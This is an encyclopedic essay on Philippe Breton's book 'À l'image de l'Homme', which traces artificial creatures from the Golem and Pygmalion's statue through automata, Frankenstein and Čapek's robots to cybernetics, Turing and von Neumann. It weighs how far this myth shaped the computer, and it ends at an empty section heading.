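# Philippe Breton's "À l'image de l'Homme" (1995): from the Golem to the computer

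## The book, its author and its question

*À l'image de l'Homme* (1995) is a short book by the French sociologist Philippe Breton about the beings that people imagine or build in the human image. Its subtitle is *Du Golem aux créatures virtuelles* ("From the Golem to Virtual Creatures"). In Jewish tradition, the Golem is a human figure of earth that comes to life through letters or the name of God; the virtual creatures exist only as programs or images. Breton argues that a single cultural tradition connects them and includes the computer. People built computers to calculate, but in his account they were also acting out a very old story in which a human being artificially makes another.

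Breton had already written a history of the computer of the more familiar kind, which covers logic, calculating machines, programming and electronic components. In this book he asks what the inventors imagined they were making. The title hints at his answer. In Genesis, God makes man in his own image. Isabelle Collet writes in *Du Golem de Prague à celui de Rehovot* (2008), a paper from a conference on the Prague rabbi of the Golem legend, that in the myths of artificial creatures man takes God's place and makes a being in the image of man. She thinks the fathers of the computer wanted to do the same.

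### Publication and readers

Éditions du Seuil published the book in Paris in 1995, in "Science ouverte", its series of science books for general readers. It has 187 numbered pages and eight pages of plates. The bibliography begins on page 181 and a filmography follows it, so Breton's story, which starts with ancient legend, takes up at most 180 pages. References to "Breton 1996" are to the same book. Collet gives that date, and so does David Bade, one of Breton's translators, in his introduction to the author, *Philippe Breton*, though Bade's own list of Breton's works has 1995.

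Serafim Ferreira's Portuguese translation, *À Imagem do Homem*, came out in Lisbon in 1997. When Bade's translation of a later Breton book, *Le culte de l'Internet*, went to press, none of Breton's other books had appeared in English. By Bade's count, English-language periodicals had reviewed only three of those others, and *À l'image de l'Homme* was not one of them. Martine Paquette's French review, *Philippe BRETON (1995), À l'image de l'Homme* (2000), appeared in *Communication*, a journal of the Université Laval in Quebec, more than four years after the book came out.

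*Automatizações no inorgânico* (Nascimento, 2006), a sociological essay on artificial creatures, lists Breton's book among five essential references on their history and anthropology. The other four are a 1928 survey of automata by Chapuis and Gélis, a 1966 book by the psychologist John Cohen on robots in myth and science, Jean-Claude Beaune's study of the automaton (1980) and Bruce Mazlish's *The Fourth Discontinuity* (1993). Breton was therefore not the first to write on the subject, and Cohen had covered both its myths and its science almost thirty years earlier. The book's own contribution, if it makes one, is to use this material to explain why the computer exists and why people talk about it as they do.

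The full text is hard to find online. The publication facts and the subtitle come from the book itself, but this account of its argument relies on a handful of scholars who discuss or cite it. Collet credits particular points to Breton alongside many of her own, Bade describes the conclusion in one sentence, and Nascimento lists the book without summarizing it. Any point attributed below to one of these scholars is therefore that scholar's version of Breton, and much of the detail about particular creatures and machines comes from other historians.

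### The road to the book

Breton came to the computer as a social scientist with an interest in its history. According to the German library record *Breton, Philippe 1951-* in KrimDok, he was born in Béthune, northern France, in 1951 and is a sociologist and psychologist who has made his career in Strasbourg. A notice of the Spanish edition of *Une histoire de l'informatique* lists his posts at the time as researcher in a group at Louis Pasteur University, lecturer in the history of computing at Strasbourg's second university, and consultant to the communications department of the University of Quebec in Montreal. By early 1996 he was a researcher of the CNRS, the French national research organisation, at a Strasbourg laboratory for the sociology of European cultures.

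His first book, *Histoire de l'informatique* (1987), already contains an early form of the later book's idea. *Informatique* is the French word for computing as a science, an industry and a culture, and Breton begins looking for its roots in a chapter titled "Automates et êtres artificiels" (automata and artificial beings). An automaton is a machine that moves by its own mechanism, often one that looks like a person or an animal. The history of artificial calculation, where most authors would begin, comes only in chapter three. The Spanish notice likewise opens with the question of how people got from ancient dreams of fantastic creatures to the computers of the day.

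In the 1987 book, the heading of chapter four, on the passage from the calculator to the computer, includes the phrase "la naissance d'une nouvelle lignée technique", the birth of a new technical lineage. Breton was thus using the word "lineage" eight years before *À l'image de l'Homme*, but he applied it to machines and to a beginning. As engineering, the computer starts a line of its own. The two books would contradict each other unless the much longer line of 1995 is of a different sort, made up of stories and intentions. It seems fair to read them that way, with the computer as a new machine and the wish behind it as an old one.

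The 1987 book won a jury prize from the French association of computing professionals in 1988. Two years later, Seuil reissued it as *Une histoire de l'informatique*, adding the indefinite article to the original title. The change suits the book's selective approach. Bade reports that the historian of science I. Bernard Cohen had nothing good to say of a history that dwelt on the founders' social and ethical views and passed over the technical details.

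In *La tribu informatique* (1990), Breton turned from the inventors to the enthusiasts. Its subtitle presents it as an inquiry into a modern passion, and Bade describes it as an anthropological study of early computer users and their relationship to their machines. Breton uses "tribe" in something like the anthropologist's sense, for a group with its own attachments, and he examines what the computer means to its members as well as what they do with it. This matters for his later argument because a story about artificial beings could hardly explain much if only a few inventors had it in mind. The enthusiasts gave Breton a second group in which to look for that story.

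The third step is *L'utopie de la communication* (1992), whose subtitle refers to the emergence of the "man without an interior". It grew out of a large survey of communication that Breton and the Canadian sociologist Serge Proulx published in 1989. According to Semir Badir (1994), writing in the review section of *Hermès*, the survey dealt with how communication spread, and the new book examined why it had come to take up so much room in modern societies. Breton traces this to the years after the Second World War. Openness looked like a safeguard after a barbarism that had depended on concealment. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, supplied a theory, and new communication technologies made it credible.

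Breton carried forward from this a changed picture of the human being. Badir reports that in the utopia Breton describes, a person has no soul and hardly a body, and consists of the capacity to communicate. Reason is not exclusive to people either, since communicating machines, above all the computer, produce it in a purer state. If exchanging messages is enough to make someone human, a machine is already a candidate, which it would be far from being if an inner life were required. A book about artificial creatures was a natural next step, because each such creature reflects a view of what its maker would have to copy in a human being.

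Breton did not believe that the computer had succeeded as a copy of the human being. In his article *Création et mémoire* (1992), he argued that a computer's "memory" cannot be compared at all with human memory, and that a machine can be said to create something only if one twists the word or misdescribes the act. On this view, talk of creative computers gives a technique a mythical dimension. He was writing about the machines of 1992, and one can think him wrong about what machines can do and still accept his historical thesis, because an old story could have moved the people who built computers whether or not they achieved what it promised.

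### Three terms

An *artificial creature* is a being with human traits that a person makes, in a story or in fact, by means other than sexual reproduction. Because the definition covers both fictional and real creatures, a statue in a Roman poem and a machine in a laboratory can both serve as evidence. Human traits need not include a human shape, so the definition covers computers as well as robots. It also covers the *virtual creature*, which exists as a program or an image and has no body of its own.

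The definition excludes ghosts, fairies and genies. Collet draws the same boundary, on the grounds that artificial creatures differ from such magical beings first of all because somebody designed and built them. Children are also excluded, since they are not artificial. Animal automata are harder to classify. Nascimento's history includes both Jacques de Vaucanson's eighteenth-century mechanical duck and his flute player, but strictly speaking only the flute player imitates a human being.

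A *founding narrative* is a story that gives a technical project its purpose. Beyond influencing or inspiring the project, it must help explain why people undertook it, or why they took it in one direction when others were open. A legend does not meet this standard if an engineer merely names a finished machine after it, because the machine would have been the same without the legend. Breton sees the story of making a being in the human image as the computer's founding narrative. He finds it indirectly in the parallels that early cyberneticians drew between people and machines, and openly in the programme of artificial intelligence.

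Breton claims that the artificial creatures form a *lineage*, one continuous cultural line that leads to the computer. Likeness alone doesn't establish this. Two stories can resemble each other because the teller of the second knew the first, or because people everywhere wonder about the same things, and only the first case is descent in the ordinary sense. *Lineage* could also mean something looser, a theme that each age takes up afresh, but then it is harder to explain why the theme should lead to the computer in particular.

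### How Breton reads his evidence

Breton treats myths, novels, machines and research programmes as evidence of what each period thought a human being was. Nobody can copy everything about a person, so makers have to choose what to reproduce, and what they choose shows what they think is essential. A craftsman who reproduces gestures and calls the result lifelike treats movement as essential, while a researcher who reproduces reasoning and leaves out the body gives that place to thought. Nascimento, working along similar lines, finds this shift in the 1940s, when Wiener, Alan Turing and John von Neumann pursued an artificial being that would imitate intelligence, whereas older automata had imitated motion.

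Fiction is as valid a source as any other in such an inquiry, which is why a book on the origins of the computer has a filmography at the back. Perhaps for the same reason, the Library of Congress classified *À l'image de l'Homme* under the arts, while it placed *La tribu informatique* under computing. Breton drew on fiction again in *À propos du « monde solaire » d'Asimov* (2000), which uses a world invented by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov to discuss information technology and the new individualism.

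In a talk on the "information highways", transcribed in February 1996, Breton observed that every new technique seems to be loaded at once, perhaps too heavily, with meaning, power and promise. He wondered whether this symbolic investment might get in the way of what the tool could do. On this view the computer is one case of a common pattern, which raises a difficulty for the book's thesis. If people load all new techniques with meaning, a myth around the computer is no surprise, so Breton needs to show that this myth existed before the machine and contributed to its making.

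The method is limited on that point because a novel is good evidence of what its author could imagine and what readers were prepared to enjoy, but poor evidence of why an engineer did anything. For that, one would want letters, memoirs, design papers or lectures in which the engineer brings up the story. The founding narrative is a historical claim that one can check where Breton has such documents, but it remains an interpretation, possibly a good one, where he has only the likeness between a tale and a machine.

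Badir's review of Breton's 1992 book gives some reason for caution here. He found the book persuasive, with each argument supporting the one before, but he thought that Breton took shortcuts to keep the synthesis coherent and picked some facts because they favoured his case. His sharpest complaint was that Breton explains both A and not-A, claiming that simple values draw people towards ideologies of exclusion but also that neither instinct nor conviction governs modern man any longer. Badir also missed any real discussion with other theorists. He was writing about a different subject, a year before *À l'image de l'Homme* came out, so his criticisms don't show that the later book has the same faults. But a thesis that covers a clay figure, a statue and a computer in 180 pages also risks explaining too much. If obedient and rebellious creatures both confirm the pattern, with or without bodies,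 it is hard to think what would count against it.

The book's history runs from the Golem to the computer, with Pygmalion's statue, automata, Frankenstein's creature and robots in between. The conclusion analyses the projects for making artificial life together with the ideas of the human being that informed them. Bade, who had bought everything Breton had published, writes that this conclusion "left me in a state of shock".

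## The creatures and how they are made

Breton's reading of artificial creatures depends on the details of their stories. The creature's material, the source of its life, its maker's aim and how it ends can be compared across works as different as a Roman poem and a Czech play. Breton certainly discusses the Golem and Pygmalion's statue, since Collet credits him with remarks on both. His history also includes automata, Frankenstein's creature and robots. This report adds Villiers de l'Isle-Adam's novel *L'Ève future* for context, but none of the scholars cited for Breton's views connects him with it.

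### Pygmalion's statue

Ovid tells the story in the tenth book of the *Metamorphoses*, a Latin poem from about AD 8. Pygmalion, a sculptor in Cyprus, is disgusted with the women around him and lives alone. He carves an ivory woman more beautiful than any woman nature could produce, and falls in love with her. Ovid doesn't name her, and the name "Galatea" was added much later. Cardoso de Castro and Cardoso de Castro quote the scene at length in *Criaturas Artificiais*. Pygmalion keeps touching the statue to check whether it is flesh, and worries that his fingers will bruise it. He brings it shells, polished pebbles, little birds and painted balls, and rests its head on soft cushions as if it could feel them.

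At the festival of Venus, Pygmalion prays for a wife like his ivory girl, because he doesn't dare ask for the girl herself. The goddess understands, and the altar flame flares up three times. When he gets home and kisses the statue, it seems warm, and the ivory gives way under his fingers like wax in the sun. They marry and have a child.

Pygmalion's skill produces only the likeness, and Venus gives it life. Wiener later used this division for his own purposes. Collet (2023) argues in *De l'argile au code* that the gods feel no jealousy and the story ends well because Pygmalion merely wants to improve on women and never tries to take over a divine power.

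### The Golem

The word *golem* occurs once in the Bible, in Psalm 139, where it means a shapeless mass or an embryo. Seligmann-Silva (2007), in *O Golem*, describes how rabbis of the second and third centuries applied it to Adam, and how medieval interpreters used it for Adam's state before God gave him a soul. Anyone who makes a golem therefore repeats the creation of Adam, as far as a human can.

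Sefaria's *The Golem*, an online collection of Jewish texts, includes the Talmudic story of an artificial man, although the word *golem* doesn't appear in it. Rava, a Babylonian sage of the fourth century, holds that the righteous could create a world if their sins did not prevent it. He creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him and gets no answer. Zeira concludes from this silence that the man is the work of the sages and orders him back to his dust. Rava's method is unknown, and his only apparent aim is to show what a righteous man can do. In the same passage, two other rabbis study the *Sefer Yetzirah*, the "Book of Creation", every Sabbath eve, create a calf and eat it.

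In the *Sefer Yetzirah*, God forms everything by weighing and combining the twenty-two letters of the Hebrew alphabet. Medieval mystics wrote instructions for a similar process, which the Jewish Museum Berlin calls "golem recipes". These combine the alphabet with the letters of God's name and include warnings that small errors can have grave consequences. According to the encyclopedia article in the Jewish Virtual Library, reversing the order of the letters undid the golem, and the rite involved ecstatic experiences. Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism on whom Seligmann-Silva relies, thought that the golem originally had no practical use and came to life only for as long as its maker's ecstasy lasted.

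The story of the prophet Jeremiah belongs to this mystical tradition. Collet places it in the *Sefer Yetzirah* in her 2008 paper and in a text going back to the Babylonian Talmud in her 2023 article. Seligmann-Silva, following Scholem, attributes it to a thirteenth-century text. His date is more convincing, because Jeremiah studies the *Sefer Yetzirah* in the story, and the artificial man in the Talmud is Rava's, not Jeremiah's.

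A voice from heaven tells Jeremiah to find a companion for his studies. He chooses his son, Ben Sira, and after three years they combine the letters and produce a man with "God is truth" on his forehead. The man has a knife in his hand and scrapes the first letter, aleph, off *emet*, the Hebrew for "truth". This leaves *met*, "dead", so the sentence now reads "God is dead". Jeremiah tears his clothes at the blasphemy. The man answers him with a parable about a great architect who, after much persuasion, taught his art to two pupils. They then worked as well as he did for half the price, and he lost his trade. In Collet's version the man adds that God made Jeremiah and his son in his own image, but now that they have made a man too, people will say there is no God except these two. He advises them to write the alphabet backwards. They do, and he turns to dust and ashes.

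Unlike Rava's man, this golem speaks, and he understands the situation better than his makers. He is dangerous even though nobody loses control of him, because the experiment has worked and people may admire the copyists and forget the original.

Jewish writers disagreed about how much of a soul a golem has. Seligmann-Silva reports that Meir ibn Gabbai, writing around 1530, thought it had a lower soul but no spirit, because it could not speak. Moses Cordovero thought it had neither, only a vitality slightly above an animal's. On this view, a golem does not die but returns to the earth, so destroying one breaks no commandment.

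The golem first appears as a servant in the sixteenth century and becomes a danger in the seventeenth. In an account of 1674, the golem of Rabbi Elijah of Chelm, in Poland, grew so tall that the rabbi could no longer reach the letter on its forehead. He told it to pull off his boots and rubbed out the letter when it bent down, but the clay fell on him and crushed him.

The best-known golem is the one in Prague, though his legend reached print only in 1841. Rabbi Judah Loew makes him out of clay and puts a paper with the name of God in his mouth. The Golem does the rabbi's chores, and in later versions he also defends the ghetto. God's creatures must rest on the Sabbath, so every Friday Loew takes the paper out. One Friday he forgets and goes to the synagogue. The Golem storms through the ghetto, smashing whatever is in his way, until Loew catches him and pulls out the paper. The Golem collapses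 into a lump of clay, in some versions on top of the rabbi, an ending that seems to come from a legend from Chelm. Macedo (2008), in *Três figurações do humano nas utopias tecnológicas*, tells a version without any accident. A Spanish general offers his whole fortune for the Golem, and Loew destroys his servant to keep him from being misused.

The Prague Golem is a worker who acts only on precise instructions and stops only when someone gives the exact order. In *L'automate comme personnage de roman*, Belleau (1972) compares this with the modern idea of a program. He draws on Abraham Moles, a professor at Strasbourg who saw the Golem as the myth of the automaton and of cybernetics.

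Collet says Breton holds that the Pygmalion story emerged in Western culture at the same time as the Golem myth in the Hebrew tradition. Whether that is right depends on what counts as the Golem myth. The rabbis' comments on Adam come within about three centuries of Ovid, which is fairly close for ancient legends, and Rava's man is only slightly later. But Jeremiah's golem came some twelve hundred years after Ovid's statue, and the runaway servant most readers think of came later still.

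### Clockwork people

People really built the automata. Nascimento traces them from the mechanical birds of Hero of Alexandria, through the figures that struck the hours on medieval church towers, to Renaissance pieces such as Leonardo da Vinci's artificial lion. Their golden age was the eighteenth century.

Jacques de Vaucanson showed his flute player in Paris in 1738. The life-size figure played a real flute by blowing into it. Falling weights drove two mechanisms. One worked bellows that sent air to the mouth at different pressures. The other turned a cylinder whose studs lifted levers to move the fingers, the lips and a metal tongue. To build it, Vaucanson had to find out what a flautist's body does to produce each note, so the machine also embodied a theory of how the flute is played.

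Vaucanson's mechanical duck followed a year later. Belleau notes that one wing alone had four hundred moving parts. The duck ate grain and seemed to digest it, but Vaucanson had loaded the droppings in advance. Belleau adds that the fashion for automata encouraged other deceptions, including Wolfgang von Kempelen's chess-playing Turk, which had a human player hidden inside. Breton saw a milder form of this in his own time. Writing about artificial intelligence, he observes that advertisers, and laboratories seeking funds, put much of their effort into blurring the line between what exists and what is only planned (*À l'image de l'Homme*, p. 52, quoted in Coulombe, *Le sismographe et l'automate*, 2007).

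The writer, built by the Swiss watchmaker Pierre Jaquet-Droz and his associates in the early 1770s, is a genuine automaton in the form of a small boy at a desk with a quill. Inside him is a stack of cams, metal discs with irregular edges. As they turn, levers riding on the edges guide his hand across the paper and press the quill down. A separate wheel selects the cams for each letter in turn, and an operator can reset it to make the boy write any text of up to forty characters. Cardoso de Castro and Cardoso de Castro liken the device to a computer program with a short memory.

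Machines like these made it easier to think of the body as a machine, although the idea is older than Vaucanson. In the seventeenth century René Descartes, who knew the moving figures in royal gardens, supposed that the body was "a statue or machine of earth" that God formed to resemble us as closely as possible. The phrase, which Nascimento quotes, happens to combine Pygmalion's statue with the Golem's earth. Descartes did not think the whole person was a machine, because he believed reason belonged to an immaterial soul and no craftsman could reproduce it. Julien Offray de La Mettrie dropped that exception in *L'Homme machine* (1747). The Design Museum Holon quotes his description of the body as "a machine which winds its own springs" and connects it with Vaucanson's flute player. La Mettrie thought even a talking automaton could no longer be considered impossible.

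Vaucanson's figures disappeared, and the mechanical writer is in a museum in Neuchâtel. Belleau argues that the success of the automata changed their role in fiction, from mostly props before 1800 to characters afterwards. In E. T. A. Hoffmann's *The Sandman* (1816), the student Nathanael falls in love with Olympia, whose walk and singing strike his friends as oddly mechanical. She turns out to be a wooden doll, and the townspeople begin to distrust human figures.

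### Frankenstein's creature

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the creature is again made of flesh. Victor Frankenstein gives up his early reading in the occult for mathematics, chemistry and physiology. Belleau stresses how methodical he is. Victor analyses the body down to its smallest elements, discovers the cause of life and then reverses the process, fitting together fibres, muscles and veins from corpses. He makes the creature very large because small parts would slow him down. Belleau thinks the source of life is electricity, though he concedes that it works rather like a vital breath. Shelley is vaguer about this than the films are. Victor speaks of a "spark" and refuses to reveal his secret.

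In passages that Macedo quotes, Victor says he cared nothing for wealth and wanted the glory of banishing disease and making people invulnerable. But when the creature opens its eyes, he is horrified and runs away. Girard (2013), in *Les enfances de l'homme artificiel*, reads what follows as a failed childhood. The creature has to learn everything alone, from bare sensations to language, and Victor never gives him a name. The creature tells Victor, "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend," and asks for a female companion. Victor agrees, then destroys her before she is finished, and the creature kills Victor's friend Clerval and Victor's bride. Victor dies pursuing him in the Arctic. The creature says he will burn himself on a pyre and vanishes across the ice, but Shelley doesn't show his death.

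The Prague Golem does damage because his master forgets to deactivate him, whereas Victor fails to be the parent his creature needs. Girard's reading fits the text well and complicates the usual moral about scientists who play God, because the creature might have been harmless with a better father.

### Hadaly

In Villiers de l'Isle-Adam's *L'Ève future* (1886), an engineer takes the role of Pygmalion. Lord Ewald loves the singer Alicia Clary for her beauty but finds her conversation so vulgar that he wants to kill himself. The engineer, a fictional Thomas Edison, offers him an android called Hadaly with Alicia's body and a better mind. Cardoso de Castro and Cardoso de Castro quote Edison's vow to draw from the clay of modern science a being that will be to us what we are to God. The being will be "made in our image", a phrase that closely matches Breton's title.

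Hadaly runs on electricity, and her conversation consists of recordings that Edison prepared in advance. Collet asks whom Ewald is really talking to when he talks to her. She also needs Ewald to believe that she is alive, and the spirit of a woman in a trance enters her. She is so convincing that Ewald, walking with her, takes her for a transformed Alicia until she tells him she is Hadaly. Fire breaks out on the ship to England, Hadaly is lost in the hold, and Alicia dies too, but Ewald mourns only the android. Belleau thinks Villiers praises science mainly to make its defeat more complete.

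### The robots

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word *robot*, from the Czech *robota*, forced labour. Chouteau and Vievard (2011), in *Représentations des robots*, point out that these robots are biological, which later readers have largely forgotten. Old Rossum, a scientist on a remote island, discovers a second way of organising living matter and sets out to make a human being, complete to the last hair, to prove that nobody needs God. Young Rossum, an engineer with no interest in theology, removes everything a worker can do without and manufactures the rest. Domin, who runs the factory, explains that the best worker is the cheapest, the one with the fewest needs.

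Helena Glory arrives to liberate the robots and marries Domin. At her urging, one of the scientists makes some of them more sensitive, and later she burns old Rossum's formula. The robots rise up and kill everyone except Alquist, a builder who still works with his hands. The robots then find they cannot make more of themselves, and Alquist cannot recover the formula even by dissecting a robot who volunteers. But two robots have fallen in love, and each offers to die for the other. Alquist sends them out into the world as a new Adam and Eve.

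In *Like robots ?*, Toudoire-Surlapierre writes that Breton's 1995 book claims the robot holds a strategic position in the birth and survival of civilisations, but she doesn't give his reasons. The word "robot" dates only from Čapek's play, so the claim makes sense for ancient civilisations only if "robot" means artificial creatures in general.

### Materials, places and sources of life

According to Collet, Breton observes that artificial creatures are made of common materials, sometimes precious but never exotic, such as the Golem's clay, the statue's ivory and the wood of Pinocchio, the puppet in Carlo Collodi's children's story. On this view, the material is not what makes the creature special. This is true of the legends, the automata and even Frankenstein's corpses, but not of *R.U.R.*, where the living matter is itself the discovery and nobody can make another robot after Helena burns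 the formula.

Collet also takes from Breton the observation that these myths occur in nearly all cultures. She cites a narrower view from the philosopher André Robinet, who found them only in civilisations with writing, because they depend on number, calculation and the combination of matter with signs. Nascimento's examples include mechanical fish and dragons in China and the golden maidservants of the Greek god Hephaestus, which fit either view. The stories above come from the Mediterranean and Europe, so they don't show which view is right.

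The creatures' source of life changes more than their material does. Alexandre Figueiredo dates the main break to the nineteenth century, when science took over from myth and religion and the makers became more ambitious. Shelley and Čapek fit that account, but Villiers fits it less well because his engineer still needs faith and a spirit. From Ovid to Čapek, the makers are men who create them without women, as Collet notes of such creatures generally.

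| Creature | Material | Source of life | Maker's aim | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pygmalion's statue | Ivory | Venus | A perfect woman | Marriage and a child |
| Rava's man | Dust | A sage's righteousness | Apparently, to show that power | Zeira returns him to dust |
| Jeremiah's golem | Earth | Combined letters | Mystical study | He tells his makers how to undo him |
| Golem of Prague | Clay | The name of God | A servant and protector | He runs wild and becomes clay again |
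| Vaucanson's flute player | Wood and metal | Falling weights | To reproduce a musician's actions | Lost |
| Frankenstein's creature | Parts of corpses | A secret "spark" | Glory and the defeat of disease | He ruins his maker and vows to burn himself |
| Hadaly | Metal and artificial flesh | Electricity, belief and a spirit | A better Alicia | Lost in a fire at sea |
| Robots of *R.U.R.* | Synthetic living matter | Chemistry | To replace God, then cheap labour | They destroy humanity, and two begin again |

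## How the argument reaches the computer

The creatures in the older stories all have bodies, most of them human. Pygmalion carves a woman before he prays for a living one. Rabbi Loew's Golem has a mouth to hold the name of God, and Vaucanson's flute player needs lips and fingers, as a human flautist does. Edison builds Hadaly to provide better conversation, but he still gives her Alicia's figure. A computer of the 1950s was a row of metal cabinets that looked nothing like a person. If it belongs with these creatures, the idea of a likeness must have changed first.

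According to Collet, the artificial creature no longer needed a human form by the second half of the twentieth century, when it took a new name, artificial intelligence. Her example is HAL 9000, the spaceship's computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Michelsen (2003), in *The Imaginary of the Artificial*, traces Breton's route from the cyberneticians to the artificial intelligence researchers. Collet, who takes much of her history from Breton, fills in the reasoning between these two stages, and readers can check it against the cyberneticians' own writings.

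### Comparing beings by what they do

The argument begins with *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a seven-page essay by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. They proposed to study any object through its output (the changes it produces in its surroundings) and its input (the outside events that modify it). They left the object's internal structure to another method, which they called functional. They defined behaviour as any change of a thing in relation to its surroundings, a definition that applies to both a cat and a torpedo.

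Most of the essay sorts behaviour into classes. In active behaviour, the object supplies its own energy, unlike a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a goal. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, even though somebody designed it for a purpose, because its hands are not heading for any final position. Some purposeful behaviour is not corrected once it starts. A frog, for example, strikes at a fly too fast to adjust its movement by sight. In other cases, signals from the goal keep adjusting the movement, which the authors call feedback. The most elaborate behaviour also involves prediction, as when a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be.

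Collet explains feedback with an electric heater. The heater warms the room until the thermostat detects the rise and cuts the current, then the room cools until the thermostat switches the heater on again. The feedback is negative because each response opposes the error that triggered it. Rosenblueth and his co-authors were also interested in what happens when such a system works badly. A machine that follows a moving light may overshoot, correct itself too strongly and swing wider each time. They saw the same problem in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. They therefore suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control feedback in voluntary movement. Their use of a faulty machine to form a hypothesis about the brain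 is a good example of the parallels Breton had in mind.

They concluded that the broad classes of behaviour are the same in machines and organisms, and that no difference in kind had so far appeared. They agreed that the insides differ greatly. Organisms consist largely of proteins and machines of metal, and the eye has millions of receptors working at once, while a television scans one point at a time, very fast. But anyone comparing behaviour can ignore these differences. Collet imagines a scale of complexity with a chair at the bottom, on which living things and appliances can be close together. An alga and a heater with a thermostat, for example, both come well below a heart fitted with a pacemaker.

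The artificial cat appears near the end of the essay. Collet uses it to illustrate the new standard. A synthetic cat is the same sort of being as a born one if it behaves identically, because both are compared with a model of how cats behave. The 1943 version differs slightly. Rosenblueth and colleagues first describe a robot that acts like an animal but is made of metal parts and vacuum tubes, the glass valves that switched current in early electronics. They then suppose that later engineers, who know more about proteins, might copy a mammal's structure as well. They remark only after this that the ultimate model of a cat is another cat, born or "synthesized in a laboratory". Their cat has a cat's flesh, so it resembles Frankenstein's creature, and the metal robot described a few lines earlier is a much better precursor of the computer.

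### A likeness without a body

In the 1943 essay, what a creature is made of no longer matters, but the essay's examples still have to move about in space. Wiener went further in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), which discusses three points at which cybernetics touches religion: machines that learn, machines that reproduce themselves, and the relations between machines and people. He observes that God is supposed to have made man in his own image, and that one can also describe ordinary reproduction as one living being making another in its image. He then argues that machines can do this too.

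Wiener uses the story of Pygmalion to define an image. As Collet explains it, the ivory statue is at first a *pictorial* image, which looks like a woman but behaves like a statue. When the goddess brings it to life, it becomes an *operative* image, which acts like a human being. An operative image of a machine is any device that has acquired that machine's behaviour, for instance by receiving instructions in a message. Collet's modern example is a computer virus, which consists entirely of data and copies itself from one machine to the next.

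Pygmalion's statue is a slightly awkward illustration, since it has the right shape all along and Venus only adds the rest. Wiener's remarks on games separate the two more clearly. He mentions a checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM that improved with experience. Wiener advises forgetting both the hardware and the physical appearance of a human player when judging such a machine. People have already learned to do this from correspondence chess, where the players are linked only by a written document and cannot tell from the moves what sort of body sent them. At this point in the argument, a program can count as an artificial creature as long as it does what the original does.

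Wiener also saw the inventor of a game-playing machine as a "limited creator", and compared his position with God's in the Book of Job, where the Devil plays against the God who made him. But he warned readers not to take his self-reproducing machines too seriously as a model of biological generation, and still less of divine creation. Collet adds that Wiener didn't really believe machines would have an independent intelligence. Breton's argument therefore takes a concept from Wiener but not the ambition, which came from other people.

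### The mind as the model

Alan Turing's article "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950) turned the bodiless standard into a test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which, so faces and voices play no part. Turing first had to define what counted as a machine. Collet notes that he wanted to exclude men born in the usual way, and that he joked that one might require the engineers to be all of the same sex. She infers that Turing regarded the machine as literally the engineers' child. The joke is weak evidence for that, but his exclusion does match the definition of an artificial creature.

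The researchers who followed him stated the aim without joking. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Michelsen quotes the prediction as typical of the field's programme. Simon's generation openly chose to reproduce thought and leave out the body, so Breton hardly needs to interpret the choice.

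### How much did the story do?

Michelsen describes Breton's founding narrative as an act of imagination that underlies the computer's logic and engineering but goes unacknowledged in most histories. This claim has a weak and a strong reading, and Breton's case looks very different depending on which one he needs.

On the weak reading, the story shaped how people understood computers, including what they called them and what they hoped and feared from them. There is plenty of evidence for this, such as the French word for computer. In 1955 IBM France wanted a French name for its new data-processing machines and consulted Jacques Perret, a professor of Latin philology. He suggested *ordinateur*, and mentioned that the Littré dictionary had the word as an adjective for God, who puts order in the world. Collet remarks that Perret had probably never even seen a computer. The name stuck, but the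 machines already existed. *God and Golem, Inc.* is mostly the same kind of evidence, because Wiener published it when computers had been on sale for over a decade.

A story can help us understand a technology in this way even if it played no part in the technology's origin. Ambrus (2020), in *The Golem Legend and the Enigma of Facebook*, thinks the golem is a better image of today's algorithms than Frankenstein's creature, because the golem obeys blindly and can still get out of control, whereas the creature is a fully human rebel. Ambrus may well be right, and his comparison doesn't depend on Facebook's engineers having thought about the golem.

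The strong reading is that the story shaped what people built, so that without it the machine would have been different or would not have existed. The most concrete support comes from Collet, who relies here on a 1990 book by Breton. She writes that John von Neumann chose vacuum tubes because they resembled neurons, although engineers found them unreliable and advised against them. Both tubes and neurons pass all-or-nothing signals at high speed. He also wanted a very large memory, because he believed memory was the true seat of reasoning. If Collet is right that his picture of the brain, rather than strict technical reasoning, settled the design that most computers still follow, then the hardware itself reflects an image of the human.

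Collet's statement that ENIAC's designers were not really trying to make a big calculating machine is hard to accept. J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly were already building ENIAC, a calculator with about 18,000 vacuum tubes, when von Neumann first heard of the project in 1944. They wanted tubes because tubes switch far faster than mechanical relays, and the US Army was paying for the machine because it needed firing tables for its guns.

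Von Neumann's 1945 report on EDVAC, ENIAC's planned successor, describes the computer's parts as organs and compares its switching elements with neurons. But Michelsen shows that the comparison was loose. Von Neumann followed Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who had treated nerve cells as elements of logic, and he announced that he would ignore the more complicated features of real neurons, such as their thresholds and the way they add up signals over time. The feature he kept was the on-off action, which the computer's tubes already had. He seems to have been describing an electronic machine in biological terms more than building a brain out of electronics.

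Wiener himself, writing with Rosenblueth and a colleague in 1943, called it "uncritical" to say that designers of machines merely try to duplicate what living organisms do. They pointed out that no known animal sends out short-wave radio and no organism rolls on wheels, and invited the reader to imagine the result if engineers had insisted on copying nature and given locomotives legs and feet.

The weak reading is therefore safe, but the strong one holds for only part of the history. The strong reading is close to obvious for artificial intelligence, since the researchers' declared goal was to reproduce human thought. For the electronic computer, it explains some of the vocabulary, especially the word "memory", and perhaps some of von Neumann's enthusiasm, but it doesn't explain why the machine exists. Breton's thesis needs that explanation because it is about the computer as a whole.

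### A paradox and a reply

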